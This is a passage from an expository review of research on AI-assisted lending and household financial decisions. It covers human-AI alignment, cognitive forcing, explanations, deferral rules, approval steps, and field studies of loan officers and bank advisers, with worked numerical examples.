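The officer's worries are informative overall. Of the applicants who worry the officer, 14% default, compared with 7% of the others. Among applicants with a 6% score, the worry usually comes from something outside the model's data, such as an employer about to close, but among those with a 12% score, it comes from old debts already included in the score.

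To make the most profit, the officer would have to refuse applicants who worry them and have the better score, but approve those who worry them and have the worse one. Few people would discover this rule, and it would look absurd to a manager. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person never becomes more willing to lend when either the score or their worry increases. On the one-year loan, the best policy that meets this condition is to approve everybody, which earns £552,000. The best policy overall earns £578,400, so the officer's private information is worth £26,400, but no rule that meets the condition earns any of it. An officer who refused everyone who worried them would earn only £511,200.

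The proposed solution is a model whose confidence is aligned with the person's. If the model and the person both rate one group of applicants as at least as risky as another, then that group's actual risk must be at least as high. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the model separately for each level of the officer's confidence. After the officer recorded a view, the screen would show an estimated risk of 24% instead of 6% for the 50 worrying applicants, and the officer could apply the usual break-even point.

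The displayed figure already includes the officer's worry, so adjusting it again would count the worry twice. With only 50 such cases, the 24% has a 95% range of roughly 12% to 36%, so the bank couldn't be sure that refusing them was right.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people about paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. People with AI advice did better than people alone on all four tasks, but they beat the AI only on cities, the task with the best alignment. Because the tasks differed in many other ways, this only suggests that alignment helps, and the researchers called for a direct experiment.

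*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same AI, but the researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, the visible cards overstated the share of reds when the pile had fewer reds than the AI's probability implied, and understated it when the pile had more.

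When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess. A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had realigned the AI's figures through multicalibration. The realignment improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for this improvement was strong among people who had started with the best guess and weak among the rest. The 2-point figure is more relevant to a bank, because a bank can adjust a model's score more easily than it can change what officers notice in an interview.

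Alignment might still help people learn from experience. Without it, an officer with four levels of personal confidence and ten possible scores would have to learn the best decision for each of 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, the officer has to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove a general version of this. Without alignment, the total regret over T decisions can grow at least in proportion to √(|H| × |B| × T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With perfect alignment, a learner can keep it to the order of √(|H| × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of AI levels.

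They tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster on everything except the income task, even though the alignment was imperfect. The test shows how much easier alignment makes the problem, but no people took part, so it doesn't show how quickly a loan officer would solve it.

The proof also assumes that the learner sees the outcome after every decision, even a refusal. This isn't true in lending, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave such cases to future work. An officer who refused all 250 worrying applicants in the example would never learn that 88% of those scored at 12% would have repaid.

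## Interaction steps that keep the judgement with the person

Loan officers and households can't count on learning from outcomes when to override a system. A designer can help by changing the steps between the question and the decision, for instance by asking for the person's own view before showing any advice. Most of these changes aim to reduce over-reliance. They usually take extra time, and some also make people reject good advice more often.

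### Asking for the person's view first

People who see a recommendation first often anchor on it, which means they adjust too little from it when they consider the case. If they write down their own view beforehand, they can compare the recommendation with it.

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tried this with investments. Their 21 participants, most of whom had invested in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), chose from 31 ETFs for a fictional client, a cautious 40-year-old investing for about ten years. In one round, GPT-4o recommended funds when they pressed a button. In another, they wrote a plan with their reasons, and GPT-4o commented on risk, diversification and overlaps.

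| Measure | Recommendation | Comments on own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Share of trades that came from the AI's recommendation, or departed from the person's plan | 45% | 23% |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said the AI gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Countries added to the portfolio, on average | 2.3 | 3.0 |

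Writing the plan took 8.4 minutes, which accounts for nearly all the extra time. The benefit is much less certain. The group was small, the researchers ran no significance tests, and the price movements they invented influenced the satisfaction ratings. Participants were evenly split on which version they preferred.

People can also end up defending their first answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which radiologists who read an X-ray before seeing an AI's advice were less likely to use the advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

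*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a quiz tournament in which nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, drafted partners from 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team agreed and recorded a first answer, saw two agents' answers with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams with AI did better than people or AI alone on questions that the organisers had written to need both. Teams missed correct AI answers in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by AI answers in 1.7%. But when one agent gave the same wrong answer as the team, the rate of missed correct answers rose to 64.5%.

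Every team answered first, so the tournament can't show whether answering first helped. It does suggest a risk for the couple, who might ask a second assistant about a plan they already favour and take its agreement as proof that the plan is good.

### Making people pause or give a reason

A cognitive forcing function is an interruption that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists or "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice with designs that made people wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, ask for it, or make an initial decision before seeing it. These steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. They also mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who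 enjoy effortful thinking.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, notes that, compared with ordinary explanations, this forcing reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall performance. This may be because people also rejected more good advice.

Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The study's 373 participants were judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

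The kind of question the system asks may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan from options that included a false one. Another said what would happen if a key step changed. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

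The assumptions group over-relied least and the what-if group most. The assumptions question's advantage was statistically significant only against the what-if question, not against having no question, although Ghosh and colleagues present it as the most effective at reducing over-reliance. Asking both questions did no better than asking about assumptions alone. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so user preference isn't a reliable basis for a developer to choose between prompts.

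### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that decision-support systems should not give recommendations. In what he calls evaluative AI, the system may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which remaining options to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. This should prevent people from fixating on one answer, whether the AI's or their own.

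Le and colleagues measured that evidence by its weight, the term that the loan officer added to the log-odds after learning about a job contract. The contract halved the odds, so its weight for "default" is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. A positive weight supports the option.

In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price it supported, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices.

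| Measure | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only, price hidden | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Seeing evidence on every price improved the Brier score and took no more time. But the researchers had chosen houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, and the result depends on that error rate. A lender would be unlikely to use such a model. Compared with a recommendation, the full evidence reduced over-reliance by 20.6 points and raised under-reliance by 6.6. If the share of wrong advice is w, the full evidence therefore prevents at most 20.6w errors per 100 decisions and adds 6.6(1 − w). The two are equal when w is about 24%. If people responded the same way to a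 model that is right more than 76% of the time, they would make more mistakes with the full evidence than with a plain recommendation.

The model in Kornowicz's experiment was close to that point, as it was right about 15 of the 20 people in the test cases. Each of the 375 participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median. Participants who could open the evidence for and against had an average Brier score of 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.200 for those without AI and 0.173 for those who saw only the recommendation. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment found neither a benefit nor clear harm from offering the evidence. Participants with the evidence buttons took about 10 seconds longer per estimate than those who saw only the recommendation, and only 63% opened both sides every time.

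Hiding a model's recommendation doesn't protect people from its error if the same error shapes the evidence they see. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and all the participants chose that price.

The couple's choice between the mortgage and the fund has no right answer, because it depends on how they value security. That is a better reason to show them evidence on each option than the results of either experiment. But both experiments used tasks with a right answer, so neither tested a choice like the couple's.

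### When explanations help

Explaining an AI's advice often makes people more confident without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 49%, but raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

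In a second study, 100 people solved similar puzzles alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. All four kinds improved accuracy, but none improved it significantly more than showing the answer alone. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16% of its wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities for each option corrected 38%. The difference was not quite significant, and the two groups saw answers from different models.

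The third study gave 80 people logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, 60% of which were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
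| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, the language model's explanations reduced both kinds of error, and people who read them did better than the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match the support to the task. Each group had only 20 people, so the ranking could change in a larger study, but the language model's explanations produced a large gain.

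*AI Watchdog* cites a finding that may explain the contrast. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A reader can test a written argument line by line, whereas checking a description of a visual pattern may be as hard as solving the puzzle. The couple can likewise check that £6,000 at 24% costs £1,440 a year, but an explanation of why a fund should grow by 4.8% a year gives them little they can verify.

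Checking also depends on having the sources at hand. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people, for each of eight factual claims, to either accept an AI's verdict or call for more research. Participants could open two source documents beside each verdict. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. People accepted 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of incorrect ones, with no significant difference between the groups.

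About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to sources on other websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. But 83% of participants without a written explanation opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one, so the explanation partly replaced the checking. Everyone had access to the documents, so the study can't show how far the documents reduced over-reliance. Some participants took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although the documents named no sources. Financial advice is full of figures that could have the same effect.

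That experiment is the one user study in a doctoral thesis by Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The thesis compares highlighted words, written reasons and step-by-step reasoning, and finds that no single form suits every task. It also distinguishes understandable explanations from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. If a screen attributes a refusal to the applicant's low income when the score actually depended on old arrears, an officer who carefully checks the income will still not have checked the reason for the refusal.

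In the quiz tournament, explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often. For a loan, the equivalent would be to show the officer the £3,000 payment that the model counted as salary, so that they can check it against the bank statement.

### Referring uncertain cases

A system can also act on its confident answers and leave the rest to a person. This is meant to reduce both needless overrides of strong advice and over-reliance on weak advice. Cohen and colleagues simulated such a rule using the answers of people who had seen probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer if the gap in probability between the AI's two most likely options was large enough, and otherwise kept the person's answer.

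Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule followed 95% of the AI's right answers, up from 76%. But it corrected only 31% of the wrong ones, down from 38%, because it accepted some confident errors that people had caught. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so nobody has worked with it. People may also behave differently when they see only the hard cases.

A gentler version shows the person every case but withholds the recommendation when the AI is likely to be wrong. Kornowicz cites an experiment in which this encouraged people to think for themselves and reduced over-reliance.

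Both versions need AI confidence that helps tell right answers from wrong ones, especially when the person and the AI disagree. In the quiz tournament, when a team and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers did little better than chance.

For a loan, the bank also has to consider what the officer could find out. In the earlier example, a signed contract for a better job halves the odds of default, and its absence multiplies them by 4/3. With a break-even risk of 16.7%, checking for a contract can change the decision only for scores between about 13% and 29%. A contract lowers a 40% risk to 25%, which is still too high, and the lack of one raises a 5% risk to 6.6%, which is still low enough to lend. A fact that triples the odds, such as an employer about to close, matters for scores as low as 6%. A bank should therefore choose which scores to refer based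 on the kind of fact its officers tend to discover, not only on the model's uncertainty.

### Approval, limits and waiting periods

An approval step makes the system stop before it moves money. The couple can then catch a wrong amount or payee, or reconsider a plan they accepted too quickly. But if the same approval box appears for every small transfer, people may confirm it without reading it.

The alternative is a standing permission that people can withdraw, as in the quiz tournament. On some questions, AI teammates could answer without asking, and a wrong answer could cost the team points and its turn. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained by muting and that teams captured 79% of the points available with perfect timing. But 73% of the time, teams muted too late, when the AI teammate might already have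 cost them points.

The players were experienced and saw each mistake at once. A household that lets an assistant move money would probably notice problems later, so a spending limit and an expiry date on the permission are safer than relying on someone to withdraw it. This is a design judgement based on a quiz that did not test payments.

A developer can calculate the cost of waiting. If the couple delay paying £6,000 off the card by a week, they pay about £28 in interest and have little to reconsider. If they wait a week to invest £8,000 from their savings, they give up about £5 of expected growth under the earlier assumptions. Investing the £8,000 in four monthly payments gives up about £32, but they can stop if their plans change, and if prices fall by a quarter after the first payment they lose £500 instead of £2,000. The couple should therefore make the card payment at once, but they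 can delay the investment.

### Who bears the cost of friction

Every extra step also makes good advice harder to follow. If the assistant is right that the couple should pay off the card, but a form makes them give up halfway, they lose £120 a month. The break-even calculation for house prices shows the same problem on a larger scale, since a step that helps people resist a poor model's advice can make them worse off when the model is good.

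Forcing steps also burden some people more than others. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, and the psychiatric study found the weakest results among those who don't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that people without expertise lean more heavily on AI as tasks get more complex, so the people who most need protection may be least able to use it. Someone who has never invested may write down an almost random plan and then defend it. Nine extra minutes is reasonable for a household making a single decision about £20,000, but it would add four and a half hours to the day of an officer with 30 applications.

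The usual reply is to add friction only when a choice is large, hard to reverse or uncertain. The arithmetic on waiting periods supports this, but the experiments described here did not test it, because they did not vary the steps with the size or reversibility of the choice. Cohen and colleagues' simulation is the closest to a test, but it covers only uncertainty. Even if the principle is right, someone has to set the thresholds. These should take account of the household's savings as well as the amount, since a payment of £500 may be trivial for one household and a month's food for another.

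### A specification for the £20,000

The specification below asks for most effort where the couple's own goals decide the answer, and for very little on the card.

| Screen | What the couple see | What they enter | What the system records | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | Questions about income, debts, spending and dates, with no advice | Figures from their statements, when the salary would stop, and what they would give up if £20,000 fell to £14,000 | Each answer, its date and its source | Some evidence: fuller details improved advice in a simulation. The question about a loss is design judgement |
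| 2. First view | A blank division of the money between card, cash, mortgage and fund | Each adult's own amounts and one reason, or "don't know" | Both answers, before any advice | Weak evidence from Reicherts and colleagues. Separate answers and "don't know" are design judgement |
| 3. Card | A recommendation to clear £6,000, with the statement and the interest calculation beside it | Yes or no | The answer and the interest rate used | Evidence from other tasks that explanations help when they are easy to check. Skipping further steps is design judgement |
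| 4. Options | Savings, mortgage, fund and a split, with possible outcomes, reasons for and against, and sources in the same window | How much to keep in cash | The options, their order, the forecasts and the model version | Mixed evidence: Le and colleagues found a benefit and Kornowicz did not |
| 5. Assumptions | The assumptions that could change the ranking, such as "we won't need this money for ten years" | "True", "false" or "not sure" for each | The answers and any change in the ranking | Weak evidence from writing tasks by Ghosh and colleagues |
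| 6. Choice | Their first views beside the options, with nothing preselected | The final amounts and one reason | How far the choice moved from each first view | Design judgement |
| 7. Approval | The payee, the amount, and how to undo the payment and at what cost | The amount, typed again, with both adults' consent for the mortgage or fund | Every confirmation, delay and cancellation | Design judgement |

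The card payment leaves as soon as the couple approve it. A payment to the mortgage or the fund waits seven days, during which either of them can cancel it. If they put £8,000 into the fund, the money goes in as four monthly payments of £2,000, and the assistant's permission ends with the last one. If they answer "not sure" about when they will need the money, the assistant suggests keeping it in savings until they know. These rules are also design judgement.

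A developer could test the screens by leaving out the second or fifth screen for a random half of households. It could then count how many households say they will need the money within three years and then put it in the fund, how many give up before paying off the card, and how many cancel during the seven days. None of these counts requires waiting ten years for the investment results.

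## Evidence from lenders and bank advisers

Most of the screens for the £20,000 are based on design judgement or on experiments with quizzes, house prices and writing tasks. Only a few researchers have studied lenders and bankers at work. Their studies include features missing from laboratory tasks, such as conversations with borrowers, targets for the number of loans approved, and customers who must decide whether to follow the advice.

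### Overriding a model that contradicts itself

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Across four conditions, the researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about each applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those made by people alone or by the algorithm alone, though the size of the improvement depended on the condition. This result is called complementarity, and people and AI did not achieve it on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined.

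In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu's university, Arizona State, interviews him about this paper. The article covers the same experiment and adds no new results. Lu explains that he and his co-authors varied whether evaluators could see the factors behind a recommendation. Seeing those factors barely changed how often people overrode the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The article's introduction gives the impression that loan officers did better because someone encouraged them to question the AI, but Lu mentions no instruction to disagree. The evidence doesn't support a bank telling its officers to challenge the model more often.

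Wang and colleagues found that useful overrides came mostly when the algorithm's output seemed to contradict itself. For example, a screen might recommend approval but list three recent missed payments among its main factors, which gives the officer a specific reason to look again. General differences between how people and the algorithm decided also caused disagreement, but this disagreement did not add value. An officer who gives income more weight than the model does will override it often, without being right more often.

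The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible, and the gains came from a small number of corrections. According to Lu, evaluators rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more borrowers who defaulted. He doesn't say how large either change was, which matters because one default can cost a lender as much as several wrong refusals.

### What officers changed in small-business loans

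Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. Loan officers made all the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. Growing competition had also led it to look for new kinds of customers.

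The AI now analyses each application using more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who usually meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer then makes the final decision and records the reasons.

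The researchers analysed about 18,500 loans approved in 2024.

| Average | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, in Chinese yuan | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit per loan, in yuan | 13,377 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers lent more, for longer and at lower rates. In 61% of these approved loans, they had overridden a recommendation to refuse.

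It is unclear whether this made money. Chen and colleagues' detailed results show an average loss equal to 0.5% of the amount lent, although they write in the introduction that officers add profit on average. The officers' terms did slightly better than the AI's on 52% of loans, but a few very bad results pulled the average down. In the results section, the researchers call the evidence on the average inconclusive.

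### Estimating the profit on a loan nobody made

The company never lent on the AI's terms, so the researchers estimated what those terms would have earned. They calculated the actual profit on each loan as what the borrower paid, including any money recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. For the AI's terms, they scaled the loan and its repayments to the amount the AI had recommended and applied the AI's interest rate. They measured the officer's contribution as the difference between the two profits, as a share of the amount actually lent.

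As a simplified example of this measure, suppose the AI recommends lending £8,000 at 18% for one year, and the officer lends £10,000 at 14.5%.

| Outcome | Profit on the officer's terms | Profit on the AI's terms | Officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower repays | £1,450 | £1,440 | +0.1% |
| Borrower defaults and the lender loses 60% | −£6,000 | −£4,800 | −12% |

If one such borrower in 20 defaults, the average contribution is −0.5%. An officer who offered everybody a larger and cheaper loan, without judging who would repay, could therefore produce much the same pattern as the real data. So the average loss may reflect the loan terms more than the officers' ability to choose borrowers.

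The estimate also assumes that the borrower would have accepted the AI's terms and then repaid or defaulted exactly as they did with the officer's terms. Under that assumption, cutting the interest rate can only lower the officer's measured contribution. But a lower rate might win a good customer from a competitor or make default less likely.

The 61% of loans that the AI recommended refusing are the hardest to interpret, because the calculation treats them as if the company had lent on the AI's suggested terms. If the company had refused these loans, it would have earned nothing from those borrowers and could have lent the money to someone else. The study therefore can't show whether the officers were right to approve them. It also can't show whether the officers turned away good borrowers, because the data don't include the applications they refused.

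Comparisons between loans are more informative, because many of these problems affect all the loans. The researchers examined when officers contributed more or less, after adjusting for the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer. This mostly compares each officer's loans with one another, so a generally good or bad officer doesn't distort the result.

### When officers gained or lost money

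Much of an officer's private information is soft information, which is hard to record in a standard data field. One officer in the study noted that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another noted that a borrower with a pending court case was the one suing. The researchers found such facts in the officers' written comments and used other records to look for signs of bad incentives and mental limits. The table converts their estimates into pounds on a £10,000 loan.

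| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Family will support the borrower | 7.7% | +£86 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +£60 |
| Officer writes long comments | 26.9% | +£52 |
| Officer discusses suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +£51 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +£22 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −£139 |
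| Officer and borrower share a hometown | 5.0% | −£105 |
| Rate no higher than the one front-line staff suggested | 17.3% | −£94 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | 55.1% | −£70 |
| Officer has less experience of the industry | 21.6% | −£68 |
| Approved in the last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −£63 |
| Approved in the half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −£37 |
| Approved at the busiest hours | 25.6% | −£24 |

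The result for shared hometowns is among the more convincing because the company assigns applications at random, so chance largely decides whether an officer and a borrower come from the same place. The researchers expected officers to be more lenient with borrowers from their own hometown, and officers did contribute less to profit in those cases.

Other rows are open to different explanations. The researchers treat a low interest rate as a sign of personal ties between the officer and the front-line employee who suggested it. But a low rate reduces profit whatever the reason for it. They treat loans from other lenders as a sign that the case was too complicated for the officer. Borrowers with such loans may also default more often, and a default loses more money when the officer has lent more than the AI advised.

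The evidence on tiredness is weakest. When the researchers considered all the circumstances together, the effects of busy hours and the time before dinner were no longer statistically significant, and the Friday effect was only marginal. The two rows on time of day overlap, so their effects are hard to separate.

In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated its officers. Until then, it had no formal policy for this, and officers' bonuses depended heavily on how many loans they approved. The new evaluation gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, family support, explained lawsuits and long comments were associated with larger gains, and the losses linked to hometown ties and Friday afternoons were no longer significant. Pressure to catch up with colleagues was still associated with lower profit. The losses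 linked to complicated cases and tiredness grew, perhaps because officers now had to think harder about each loan.

No comparable group of officers stayed on the old policy, so some other change between the two halves of the year may explain the difference. Still, the pattern fits what a lender would expect. Officers who gain from every approval have a reason to find good news about an applicant, and holding them responsible for defaults as well gives them a reason to check it.

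*The Value of Man in AI + Man* also describes research on car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in which human underwriters did worse than a machine. The underwriters had an incentive to win business by setting interest rates too low, and they handled complex cases less well than the machine did. Both problems resemble the ones in Zhejiang, although in the car-loan study the people and the machine worked separately.

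### A banker's name on the advice

Involving a person in AI-assisted advice can also affect whether customers follow it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how advice was made and used at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans to other people. The advice on each loan consisted of a recommendation on whether to invest and one of seven risk levels.

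The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans, and it predicted default correctly 73% of the time. In September 2021, each of 27 bankers from two branches assessed ten loans from a set of 24. For each loan, they made an initial recommendation, saw the AI's risk level but not its recommendation, and then made a final recommendation. Each banker could earn €10 for a correct initial recommendation on one randomly chosen loan and €10 for a correct final recommendation on another.

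The bankers moved towards the AI's judgements but did not always adopt them. Their final recommendation matched the AI's in 70% of cases, and their risk ratings differed from the AI's by an average of about one level. Their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 27 bankers, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2, so they show no clear harm but do not establish that quality stayed the same.

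The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, such as the borrower's income and the loan's purpose, and they couldn't interview the borrower. This stage therefore tests whether bankers spoil good advice when they have little to add. It can't show what they might contribute with information of their own.

In October and November, research assistants recruited customers at the two branches, and 130 gave usable answers. For each of ten loans, a customer received €100, decided whether to invest or keep it, saw advice and decided again. At least one customer in ten, chosen by lottery, was paid the real result of one decision.

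One group received the AI's advice, and a second received advice from "a banker working with AI". A third group received the same advice as the second, but the bank didn't tell them that an AI had contributed. The bankers' advice on each loan was the recommendation and risk rating they had given most often.

On the four loans for which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it in their final decisions 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when the AI advised alone. The researchers then analysed all ten loans, adjusting for differences in the advice and in customers' first decisions. They also ran an online experiment in 2024 with 87 participants with usable data, in which both groups saw identical advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time.

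| Comparison | Increase in advice followed when a banker was involved |
|---|---|
| Bank customers, all loans | 15.5 points |
| Bank customers, riskier loans | 21.3 points |
| Bank customers, less risky loans | 9.4 points, not statistically significant |
| Online participants, all loans | 7.1 points |

Customers who knew only of the banker followed the advice about as often as those who also knew of the AI, so they probably weren't reasoning that two advisers are better than one. The online participants even expected a banker alone to be less than 70% accurate.

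Yang and colleagues attribute most of the effect to emotional trust, the comfort people feel in relying on an adviser. In the online experiment, a banker's involvement raised this trust among people who were unsure of their decisions, and people with more of it followed the advice more often. But accounting for emotional trust reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, which leaves most of it unexplained. The researchers also tested four other explanations, including shared responsibility and trust in the adviser's competence, and found no similar pattern for any. Emotional trust is a plausible explanation, but a sample of 87 people is too small to establish how much of the effect it explains.

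### Persuasion helps only when the advice is good

In the branches, customers did better when they followed advice more closely. The researchers estimate that customers' final payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved, mainly because of the riskier loans. The estimate uses a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to the difference between losing almost everything and keeping the €100, so it doesn't mean that customers had 45% more money on average.

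The advice was right on seven of the ten loans, so extra trust had a good chance of helping. Suppose a customer and an adviser disagree about 100 investments, and a banker's name persuades the customer to switch to the adviser's choice on 15 more of them. If the adviser is right in 70% of those cases, the customer corrects 10.5 decisions on average and spoils 4.5, a net gain of six. If the banker's name is just as persuasive but the adviser is right in only 40%, the customer corrects six and spoils nine, a net loss of three.

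The important measure is how often the advice is right when the customer would have chosen differently. An adviser who is right 70% of the time overall may be right less often in those cases, for instance when customers know something about their own needs that the adviser does not. The bank's advice was also meant for a typical customer. A recommendation can correctly predict that a borrower will repay and still be wrong for a couple who will need the money within a year.

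A banker's approval of the AI's advice may affect customers in much the same way whether or not the banker has checked it. If the couple's bank put an adviser's name under the assistant's plan, they might trust the plan more even if the adviser had barely read it. The bank would gain from that trust if it sells the recommended fund. It should therefore add an adviser's name only when the adviser has checked the plan against the couple's circumstances.

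### Reviewers and unfair lending

A loan officer who can see why a model recommends refusal might notice that it is treating a group unfairly. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Some explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being non-White or female. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the AI, even though following its recommendation would have earned the most profit.

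But when their bonuses depended on repayment, people asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, since someone who hasn't seen the bias can make the more profitable decision with a clearer conscience. The avoidance faded when he presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, which supports his interpretation. Hiding those details doesn't solve the problem, though, because people may be more willing to read the explanations but can no longer see the unfair treatment in them.

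This complicates the lesson from Zhejiang, because paying officers for the quality of their loans may make them check a borrower's story more carefully but may also make them less willing to find out whether a profitable recommendation is unfair. Repayment is only one part of a good lending decision, and an officer paid on repayment alone has little reason to consider the other parts.

Chan's second experiment found a different reason why people ask for too few explanations. An explanation can show whether the model already knows what the officer knows. In the earlier example, a signed contract for a better job lowers an applicant's risk of default from 20% to 11%. If the model has already counted the contract, the risk is still 20% and the officer should refuse the loan. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely:

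| What the officer does | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Approves without knowing whether the model counted the contract | £80 |
| Reads the explanation and approves only if the model did not count it | £200 |

The explanation is worth £120 here, but only to someone who works out what they would do after each possible answer. Participants did not reason this way and undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate.

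*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made better decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations, and that this combination also reduced gender bias. The experiment varied the same two things as *The Power of Disagreement*, and the papers share two authors. They may draw on the same data, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation.

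Loan officers can also reduce mistaken refusals while still treating groups unequally. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 30 men and 30 women, and its officers then overturn the refusals of 15 men and no women. The bank now makes fewer mistakes, but only men have benefited. A bank has to count mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals separately for each group to find out whether its officers correct unfair lending.

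The bank should also test the model by group before any officer sees it, because an individual officer sees one application at a time and may have a financial reason not to look closely. If explanations are meant to reveal unfairness, the bank can show them with every recommendation instead of waiting for officers to ask. This is a design judgement based on Chan's results, and the bank would still need to check whether officers read the explanations.

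### What an officer needs to make a good override

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 experts on German consumer lending. Ten worked for lenders, and the others came from organisations such as a credit bureau, the financial regulator and debt advice services. The study describes how lenders organise human decisions but doesn't measure whether those decisions were good.

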